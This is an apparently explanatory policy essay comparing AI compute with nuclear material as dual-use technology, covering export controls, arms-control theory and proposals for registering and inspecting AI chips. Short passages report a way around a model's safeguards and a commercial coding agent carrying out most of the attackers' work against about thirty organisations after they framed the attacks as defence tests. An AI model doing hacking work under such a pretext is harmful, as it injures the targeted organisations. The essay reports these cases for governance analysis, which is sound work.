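# AI compute and nuclear technology as dual-use technologies, and what the comparison means for governance

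## What makes nuclear material and AI chips dual-use?

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military applications or, more broadly, one that can do both good and serious harm. Nuclear technology is the standard example, because the machines that prepare uranium for a power station can also, with more time, prepare it for a bomb. Over the past few years, governments have begun to treat the chips behind artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. An AI chip is a high-end processor specialised for AI work, unlike the chips in phones, cars and ordinary computers. The same thousands of chips that run a customer-service assistant can also train or run a system that finds flaws in other people's software and writes the code to exploit them.

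Some people who work on AI policy have looked to nuclear history for guidance. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare uranium with AI compute, the computing power used to build and run AI systems. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examines how states have checked each other's compliance with nuclear treaties and what would carry over to AI. Baker expects significant differences as well as similarities.

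### Two meanings of one term

The European Union's 2021 export-control regulation defines "dual-use" items as goods, software and technology that can be used for both civil and military purposes. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*, the regulation's list includes nuclear materials and equipment, electronics, computers, lasers and aircraft propulsion, and a company needs an authorisation to export anything on it. The American rules use the term similarly, but they include terrorism and weapons of mass destruction alongside military uses.

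The other meaning, benefit against harm, owes much to biology. In 2004 a report for the US National Research Council, usually called the Fink Report, described research whose results someone could directly divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Influenza experiments made the definition matter. One team reconstructed the 1918 pandemic virus, and others later altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between mammals. The scientists defended the work as protecting public health, while critics saw an unprecedented danger to the public. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) compares the two meanings and points out that looser versions of the benefit–harm definition are too broad. If "dual-use" covers anything that people could use for good or bad purposes, it covers kitchen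 knives. The paper suggests requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, whether through malice or negligence.

Writers on AI safety have tended to merge the narrower meaning of "dual-use", civilian and military, with the broader one, beneficial and harmful. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential report, refers to technologies with peaceful and military aims "or, more generally," beneficial and harmful ends. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the broader meaning into American policy with the term "dual-use foundation model" (a foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model). The order's test did not require a military customer, only high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and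 automating the discovery of software vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) borrowed the order's wording after finding no standard definition for AI and conflicting definitions in other fields. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The ambiguity of "dual-use" matters little for nuclear technology, because nuclear controls mainly aim to prevent nuclear weapons, which are both harmful and clearly military. An AI product can fit one meaning but not the other, and the clearest example so far is an episode from June 2026.

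On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, and it objected to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The American military was not a customer at the time. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March and required the armed forces to stop using its models (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable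 and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic said that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that rival models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government had published no criteria that outsiders could use to judge how dangerous the models were. By 30 June the department had lifted the restrictions after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

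Skill at breaking into computers is arguably a military capability, whoever sells it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's commercial coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which the attackers had presented to it as a test of defences. But the agent was an ordinary commercial product, so a customs inspection for military goods would have found nothing.

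AI can also have military uses without needing much compute. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises American policy for focusing on the models that take the most computing power to train, when plausible weapons uses such as targeting, autonomy and cyber operations can run on less restricted hardware. A small program that picks targets for a drone is plainly military, but a rule about very large training runs would miss it. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, concede this limit for specialised military AI. Compute controls may therefore do much to limit harmful general-purpose models but very little to limit AI weapons.

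### From ore to reactor fuel or a bomb

Uranium is about as common as tin. Its concentration in ore ranges from 0.03% to 20%, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's brochure *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. A mill, usually close to the mine, crushes the ore and treats it chemically to produce yellowcake, a yellow powder that is more than 80% uranium. Yellowcake cannot yet fuel most reactors or make a bomb, because 99.3% of its uranium is uranium-238 and only 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element, differing slightly in mass) that readily sustains a chain reaction.

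Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. An enrichment plant feeds the gas into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. Most power stations need uranium that is 3 to 5% uranium-235. A fuel factory converts gas enriched to that level into an oxide, presses and bakes the oxide into pellets about a centimetre across, and packs the pellets into metal rods. The rods spend three to six years in a reactor.

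A uranium bomb needs the same isotope as reactor fuel, at a higher concentration. Uranium is highly enriched at 20% or above, and weapons-grade material is typically at 90% or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) notes that operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make bomb material. They can also dilute highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Enriching uranium by the first few per cent takes much of the time and effort, so a state that already enriches for its power stations may be only months from having enough material for one weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* calls this interval the breakout time, and adds that building the weapon itself takes further technology.

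Plutonium offers a second route. In a reactor, some uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. This happens in essentially every reactor, as IEER's *Fissile Material Basics* explains, whatever the owner intends. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, mixed with leftover uranium and highly radioactive waste, and a reprocessing plant must separate out the plutonium before anyone can use it. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because it separates different elements rather than two forms of one element, but the radioactivity offsets that advantage because workers need heavy shielding and remote-controlled equipment.

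States that want plutonium for weapons usually make a purer grade in special reactors, and the Council on Foreign Relations treats such a reactor as a warning sign. But the absence of one is only limited reassurance. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that plutonium from ordinary power reactors would also work in a bomb, and that even a misfire could explode with the force of a thousand tons of TNT.

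The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists seven activities, from mining to reprocessing, that all belong to a peaceful fuel cycle. None by itself signals an intention to build weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing attract most of the attention because anyone who masters either one can later make bomb material. A commercial improvement in either therefore also has implications for weapons. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton (2016) gives the example of Silex, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. General Electric acquired the rights in 2006, hoping it would be cheaper than centrifuges, and its joint venture with Hitachi later advertised that a Silex plant would be smaller and use less energy. Acton asks whether a secret Silex plant would also be harder to find.

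### From a chip design to a running model

The AI supply chain begins with a chip design. A fabrication plant then makes the chip, using machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Very few companies can do each of these jobs, and according to Sastry and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC alone makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. The finished chips go into data centers, where operators wire thousands of them together. These data centers are hard to overlook because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 chips that Amazon's cloud division had announced by early 2024 would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

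In the data center, developers use the chips to train models. They pass very large amounts of data through a program and adjust its internal numbers, called the model's weights, until its outputs improve. The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Between 2010 and early 2023, that number doubled roughly every six months for notable models, much faster than chips became cheaper, because developers kept buying more chips. Further training on a narrower task, called fine-tuning, typically takes far less compute.

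Running a trained model, as a chatbot does to produce each answer, is called inference. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands used to train it, but a popular service runs many copies. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that inference already used most of the world's AI compute.

Uranium being processed for a bomb differs measurably from uranium being processed for a reactor. In the AI chain, it is much harder to say where dangerous and civilian uses diverge. According to Kahn, for example, Anthropic built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, and safeguards kept Fable's users from the model's strongest hacking abilities. The product for the general public and the one that worried the government therefore used the same underlying model.

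The nuclear chain also ends in a material, enriched uranium, while the AI chain ends in a file, the model's weights. Using up uranium or giving it away leaves the owner with less. Chips are physical too, so an owner can count them, refuse to sell them or unplug them. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and a recall like Anthropic's is impossible. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot announced it in July 2026 and promised to release the weights. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

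### The tools and the institutions

Governments that want the benefits of a dual-use technology without its worst uses have a fairly short list of tools:

- Accounting: a state declares how much controlled material or equipment it holds, and where.
- Inspection: outsiders visit the declared sites, measure what is there and leave cameras or seals behind.
- Export licences: a seller names the buyer, the destination and the intended use before the goods leave the country.
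- Thresholds: a rule applies only above some number, such as 20% uranium-235 or 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute.
- Access bargains: a state receives the peaceful technology in return for accepting limits on the dangerous use.

Two institutions promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five states as nuclear-armed, and the other states that join promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, partly in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both promotes and inspects that peaceful technology. Its inspections are part of a system called safeguards, which the IAEA defines as technical measures for verifying that nobody misuses nuclear facilities or diverts nuclear material from peaceful use. The IAEA applied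 safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

AI has no such treaty or inspectorate. American governments have relied mainly on export licences and thresholds, and Woodward and Rogoyski trace how the licences expanded from physical goods to less and less tangible things. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its successor rescinded that rule in May, before the main obligations took effect. The order of June 2026 went further, to a model that customers were already using.

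The nuclear example is attractive because its controls have a track record. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the IAEA's system, though an earlier, weaker version repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. In 2016, Acton called the management of dual-use nuclear technology remarkably successful to date but increasingly stressed. That success depended on specific features of uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them. AI chips are now also called dual-use, but they may not share the features that made nuclear controls work.

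## Which features of a dual-use technology make agreements on it possible?

Almost every technology that armies use has a civilian relative, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have signed treaties on some of these technologies, such as missiles and warships, but have failed to agree on others, such as cyber weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely a state uses the technology across its armed forces and its economy.

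Both properties matter because arms control requires states to reveal information that can be used against them. A state will not sign a treaty unless it can catch the other side cheating, but what it learns while checking may also show it where to strike in a war or what to copy in peacetime. States need more monitoring to detect cheating if the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike. The same monitoring does more damage if the technology is widespread, because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the treaty.

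### Two properties and four combinations

Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge distinguishability, meaning how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones. The first is physical difference. A warship has guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while some lethal biological agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. The second is whether the military product needs its own equipment and manufacturing methods, since a shared development path lets a state do most of the work openly. The third is how the technology is deployed. In the 1970s, civilian space rockets stood on open launch pads, while missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges. The fourth is the speed of conversion. If a state needs years to turn civilian equipment into weapons, others have time to notice.

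Integration has two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost. A pervasive technology has many different uses, and a low cost per unit helps it spread. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, and assume governments worry more about military secrets than commercial ones. Their example is a treaty limiting armed drones. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns how many drones the country could build in a war, and may learn how a commercial competitor designs its power systems.

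Combining the two properties gives four situations, with different prospects for agreement:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Best prospects: checking is easy and reveals little. 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970 | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology |
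| **Wide use** | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft | Worst prospects: states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. 5 cases, including cyber weapons and, after 1970, space technology |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The bottom left-hand corner is the most crowded, and warships show how agreements there can work. In 1922 and 1930 the naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections. Large guns and heavy armour were hard to disguise, and shipyards usually built warships to order but mass-produced merchant ships, so each power could rely on its own intelligence. When states allowed inspections of technologies in this group, they restricted those inspections. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles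 permitted very intrusive visits, but only for a set number of years.

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Five changed so much over time that they count twice, which makes 29 episodes. According to *Dual Use Deception*, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

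This score is weaker evidence than the negotiating histories, because the same two scholars devised the theory and graded the cases, and "modest prospects" is compatible with either a treaty or no treaty. Nuclear technology and early long-range rockets are both in that group. States reached an agreement on one and failed to reach one on the other, yet the scholars count both as strong support for the theory. The prediction for the dead zone is bolder, but only five cases fall there. States considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons without reaching an agreement. They did sign a treaty on biological weapons, though a badly flawed one. For motor vehicles, the table of results lists no agreement and no attempt at one.

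### Missiles and satellites

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American reconnaissance satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but American analysts could not separate the space programme from the missile force because both used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked to inspect civilian launch sites as well as military ones. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

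By the early 1970s, space launchers had become larger, still burned liquid fuel, and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. In 1971 American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to changes in the rockets rather than to better satellites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it agreed with the Soviet Union on missile limits in the SALT I and SALT II negotiations.

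A rival explanation is that both governments had reason to reduce nuclear risks after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that their arsenals were roughly equal by the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe accept that this made a deal more attractive, but argue that it does not explain why the earlier talks broke down over inspections. They are probably right about the earlier talks. It is harder to tell which cause explains the later success, because the arsenals became roughly equal at about the same time as the rockets became distinguishable.

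Space technology changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American officials were confident they could identify a Soviet weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification there. Over the next decade, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre close to other craft and dock with them, so the same vehicle could repair a satellite or wreck it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to sell satellite services to shippers and surveyors.

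Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans replied that they would never use it as one but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections close enough to help would disclose too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

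The timing supports Vaynman and Volpe's case, because a general breakdown in relations cannot explain why the superpowers reached agreement on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. They signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which ended the thaw in relations, came only that December. In the late 1980s, the same governments worked out elaborate missile inspections but again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons.

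But the superpowers may have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than they wanted a ban. President Carter authorised tests of American anti-satellite systems against objects in space, according to a history of the programme in War on the Rocks, and the Reagan administration thought space weapons necessary. Senior officials also recognised that Reagan's planned missile defences could be used against satellites. His administration therefore had a strong reason to conclude that a ban could not be verified.

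The difficulty may still have been real, since officials can use a genuine technical problem for political ends. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven, but neither number came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. This would have been hard to do, but they could treat any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. The treaty that states signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

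### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological technology have narrow military uses, since only specialised units handle the weapons, but very wide civilian uses. The military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart. Sarin, a nerve agent, is a clear, odourless liquid, and so is ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound. Many chemical plants can also switch quickly from making ordinary products to making poison gas.

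States agreed on an intrusive inspection system for chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and sorts chemicals into three lists by how much legitimate use they have. Inspectors can physically access any site, although the host may cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, but according to Vaynman and Volpe, they found the inspections tolerable because they already dealt with government inspectors at home and helped write the procedures. Their technology was also mature and widespread by the 1990s, so a foreign inspector had relatively little to steal.

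The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it but invested heavily in a secret weapons programme. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the effort collapsed in the early 2000s. Biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections because, unlike chemical companies, they had valuable new research to protect. The original treaty was possible partly because the United States cared little about verification. It had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, and it expected the Soviet Union to see little point in cheating.

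These cases expose a weakness in the theory. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology receive the same scores, as hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration. Yet chemicals are placed in the group with modest prospects and biotechnology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe separate them by whether military or commercial worries weighed more, which they judge from the negotiating record. No one could have predicted from the scores alone which treaty would get inspectors. The age of the industry and its experience of regulation seem to have made the difference, and neither is among the six attributes.

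### Why states accepted nuclear inspections

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to distinguish on all four counts. Both kinds of programme use the same plants and follow the same path until the final stage of building the weapon. A state can accumulate the material for a bomb at openly declared sites, and once it has enough, it can quickly convert that material into a weapon. In 1968 State Department analysts concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would also be the closest to a bomb.

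The score is low even though bomb-grade uranium differs measurably from reactor fuel, because the difference is inside the plant's pipes and containers, and outsiders need access to detect it. An American official explained in 1967 that a government could often find another country's nuclear facilities by itself but could rarely tell what went on in them without inspection. In the nuclear case, access was useful because inspectors who got inside had something definite to measure.

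Nuclear technology is also niche, and Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states could accept inspections. For seventy years its uses have been electricity, explosives and radioisotopes (radioactive materials for purposes such as medicine). It is expensive and usually kept at sites away from other industries and military bases. An inspector at an enrichment plant can therefore learn a good deal about enrichment while learning almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 2015 Iran opened its nuclear programme to one of the most intrusive inspection systems ever devised, but refused to discuss limits on anything else.

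West Germany is Vaynman and Volpe's main example. During the negotiations over the NPT in 1967, West Germans worried that the IAEA would send inspectors from communist countries, who would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They did not complain that inspectors would learn about the rest of the country's defences. Inspections also benefited West Germany, because the Soviet Union had less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

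The original document, *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), supports only part of this account. Hughes, who directed the US State Department's intelligence bureau, surveyed the debate for the department. He attributed the fear of espionage to members of parliament and scientists, and he did describe it as a fear for nuclear technology alone. Western officials answered that a country could reject any particular inspector. Hughes believed that West Germans opposed the treaty mainly because they resented permanent inferiority to Britain and France and suspected a deal between Washington and Moscow behind their backs, rather than because of economic objections like this one. Some also wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force.

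By April 1967, Hughes's *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty* suggested that Bonn might be trying to kill the treaty while avoiding the blame. American officials wrote some West German suggestions into the draft, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), but the West German government stayed divided. As the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* recounts, West Germany signed only in November 1969, after an election had made Willy Brandt chancellor, and ratified the treaty in 1975. The isolation of nuclear technology made one objection easy to answer, but it took a change of government to get West Germany to sign.

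### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe place artificial intelligence in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would therefore need to examine how the systems work internally. States would refuse this access because AI will be part of so many weapons and commercial products that even a brief look at one algorithm could expose others. They think this problem will remain even after the effects of AI become clearer.

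One proposed alternative is for states to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. States would agree not to use AI in certain ways and would watch for the effects of those uses, without trying to control who possesses it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 worked this way. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them, so nobody had to inspect factories.

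The drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a cyberattack on a single company, since the victim can recover and the attacker can be punished. It is much less reassuring if the danger lies in a model that others can copy. Daley points out that states that find out about such a model after training has finished learn of it too late for the information to serve as a warning.

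The forecast has had one recent test. In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful or indiscriminate weapons, considered whether to negotiate legal rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The participants agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status by consensus. Vaynman and Volpe would expect this outcome, but the reason they give may not be why it happened. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Løvold also stresses the consensus rule, which lets a single state block the rest. Two powerful states that want to keep their options open could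 have produced the same result even if autonomous weapons were easy to inspect.

### Where a large cluster of AI chips would fall

The forecast is about AI systems and algorithms. It does not directly cover AI compute, and the data set has no case of compute either. Vaynman and Volpe included only complete weapons and platforms and left out components, giving a microprocessor in a rocket as one example.

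Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix briefly scores some of the excluded technologies. It rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe don't count them as evidence because states have had so little interest in limiting them. That is a fair precaution, since the absence of a treaty nobody wanted is not evidence about verification. But they slightly overstate the lack of interest. Their data set treats export-control regimes as agreements, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, has covered high-performance computers since the 1990s. Still, no one has tried to negotiate nuclear-style inspections of computing, so there is no record of success or failure against which to test the theory.

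"Semiconductors" is also far too broad a category, since it includes the chips in washing machines. A cluster of tens of thousands of AI chips is a more specific object. Scored on the same six attributes, it compares with an enrichment plant roughly as follows:

| Attribute | Enrichment plant | Large cluster of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Civilian and military plants can look identical | The same chips, networks and cooling serve either use |
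| Development path | Shared until work on the weapon itself | Shared, sometimes down to the same trained model |
| Deployment | A declared civilian site can produce bomb material | One site can serve companies and armed forces together |
| Speed of conversion | Up to months | Possibly hours, by changing the software |
| Pervasiveness | A few specialised uses | Many kinds of work across the economy |
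| Marginal cost | High | High to build, much lower to rent |

Civilian and military uses are at least as hard to tell apart in a computing cluster as in an enrichment plant, and a cluster can switch between them faster. A state that wants bomb-grade uranium has to keep its centrifuges running, which gives inspectors time to notice. The owner of a cluster can stop one job and start another on the same machines.

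A cluster is, however, easy to find because it draws so much power. This is of limited help, because distinguishability concerns what a site is for, and outsiders who find a data center still cannot tell what happens inside. The American official's 1967 remark about nuclear facilities would apply almost unchanged. Nuclear inspectors could determine a facility's purpose by measuring uranium, and the prospects for AI agreements depend heavily on whether inspectors could find something comparable to measure in a data center.

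Cost is the hardest attribute to score because very few organisations can afford to build a large AI cluster, as with an enrichment plant, but cloud companies let customers use AI chips without buying them. Vaynman and Volpe faced the same question with satellites, which also remained expensive. They scored space technology as highly integrated from the 1970s onwards, partly because commercial services let customers use satellites without buying one. By that precedent, AI compute is also highly integrated into civilian use.

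Military integration depends on who uses the site. Daley observes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector there could learn which facilities matter to national security, how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Such a cluster belongs in the dead zone. A cluster that only trains commercial models, with no military or intelligence customers, would have the same scores as chemical and biological technology: military use hard to distinguish from civilian use, narrow military use and wide civilian use. For those two technologies, commercial secrecy decided whether inspections were possible. AI companies now resemble biotechnology companies more than chemical ones, because they are developing valuable new methods and have little experience of foreign or even domestic inspectors.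 A government could improve its chances of a deal by keeping military work in separate data centres, just as nuclear plants are separate from other military sites.

The score also depends on what a treaty would prohibit. If it banned military uses of AI, inspectors would have to work out the purpose of each computation, and the pessimistic forecast would apply in full. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain threshold and let the other monitor it. Inspectors would have to establish only how much computing the run used, not its purpose, and a very large run is hard to hide. A state could still spread the work over several sites, or find a more efficient method that produced a dangerous model with a run below the threshold.

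An agreement of this kind would make cheating easier to spot, but disclosure would still be damaging. That would move AI compute some way from the dead zone towards the group that includes warships and aircraft, where states reached agreements by relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspections. Daley is more cautious and says that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases" of missiles in silos and biotechnology. That caution is reasonable, because an intelligence service can't tell the size of a training run from a photograph of a data center the way it can recognise a battleship.

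Daley also doubts that states can treat detection and disclosure as separate problems. Better analysis, including by AI, may find more violations in the same data but also extract more secrets from it. A state that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Improved monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

### When states do not want a deal

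Vaynman and Volpe set aside interests, the balance of power and domestic politics to isolate the effect of technology. They suggest that politics may matter most where the technology causes few difficulties. Long-range missiles, which belong to the group most favourable to agreements, have since provided an example. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*), even though missile silos were no harder to tell from space-launch sites than they had been in the 1970s.

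A lack of parity may be a particular obstacle to agreements on AI. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to discuss nuclear arms control until it has caught up with the United States. Daley expects AI monitoring to appeal to both countries only if neither believes that a temporary lead will last. A country that expects its lead to become decisive would lose by warning its rival, however well the monitoring protected its secrets. Baker is more hopeful about borrowing from nuclear verification, but also expects states to be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear technology.

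Domestic opposition to an AI agreement would take a different form from West Germany's in the 1960s. AI companies, cloud providers, chip makers and intelligence agencies would all have to carry out the agreement, and each has secrets to protect. Any of them could argue that the proposed monitoring was too weak to trust or too intrusive to allow.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks because the NPT requires only the states that gave up nuclear weapons to admit IAEA inspectors. West Germany, for example, was asked to accept inspections for a weapon it did not have. President Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities as well, to show that the inspections were harmless, but the treaty did not require it. A treaty on large training runs, by contrast, would have to begin with the United States and China, the countries with the most to hide.

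## What in AI computing corresponds to uranium, and where does the match fail?

Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and inspectors of an AI agreement would need something comparable. Sastry and colleagues suggest AI chips. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, they compare the steps in producing enriched uranium and an AI model. Mining, which produces yellowcake, corresponds to fabrication, which produces chips. Enrichment corresponds to training, and enriched uranium to the trained model. An enrichment plant turns yellowcake into low-enriched uranium for reactors or highly enriched uranium for bombs, much as a developer uses chips to train a model that ends up below or above some level of capability.

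In both chains, each step is slow, difficult and expensive, so outsiders have time to notice it, and the end product can do good or harm. Both also have a measure of quality, which is the enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips. But the enrichment level shows how close the end product is to bomb material, while operations per watt describes only the chip, and a very efficient chip may be used just to recommend videos.

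Sastry and colleagues correct the uranium analogy themselves in a footnote. A chip processes data, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant. A centrifuge changes the uranium that passes through it and can then process more, just as a chip that has finished training one model can start on another.

| Nuclear chain | If chips are like uranium | If chips are like centrifuges |
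|---|---|---|
| Material that goes in | Chips | Training data |
| Machine that does the work | No clear counterpart | AI chip |
| Site | Data center | Data center |
| Process | Training | Training |
| Product | Trained model | Trained model |

The correction matters because data, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, is much harder to control than uranium. Chips are the part of the process that a government can lock up or refuse to sell, so the analogy mainly supports controls like those on centrifuges, which are only one part of the nuclear system.

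### Counting machines instead of material

Controls on a material work like bookkeeping. Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7 kilograms of uranium-235. The plant ships 120 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4%, so the fuel contains 4.8 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 2.2 kilograms should still be in the 880 kilograms of leftover uranium. If inspectors find much less than that, someone may have diverted the missing uranium. The method works because enrichment moves uranium-235 without creating or destroying any.

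A data center's inputs and outputs don't balance in this way. Training uses data without removing the original copy, and it produces model weights without using up the chips. A stolen chip can therefore help to train one model after another, while a stolen kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb. A designer of AI controls has to find out how many machines there are, where they are and what they are doing.

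Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

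Each country would have 120 days to move all such clusters to declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

Other articles of the treaty cover how countries use the chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access so they could tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

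Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a gentler start, in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a registry. Every top-end chip could carry a unique identity number. Checks on how the chips are used would come later.

Some nuclear agreements have limited machines as well as material. The 2015 deal with Iran, for example, capped both its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Centrifuges in an enrichment plant only enrich uranium, so their number is a good guide to how fast a country could make bomb material. But the number of chips shows only how much computing a country could do, because chips have many uses.

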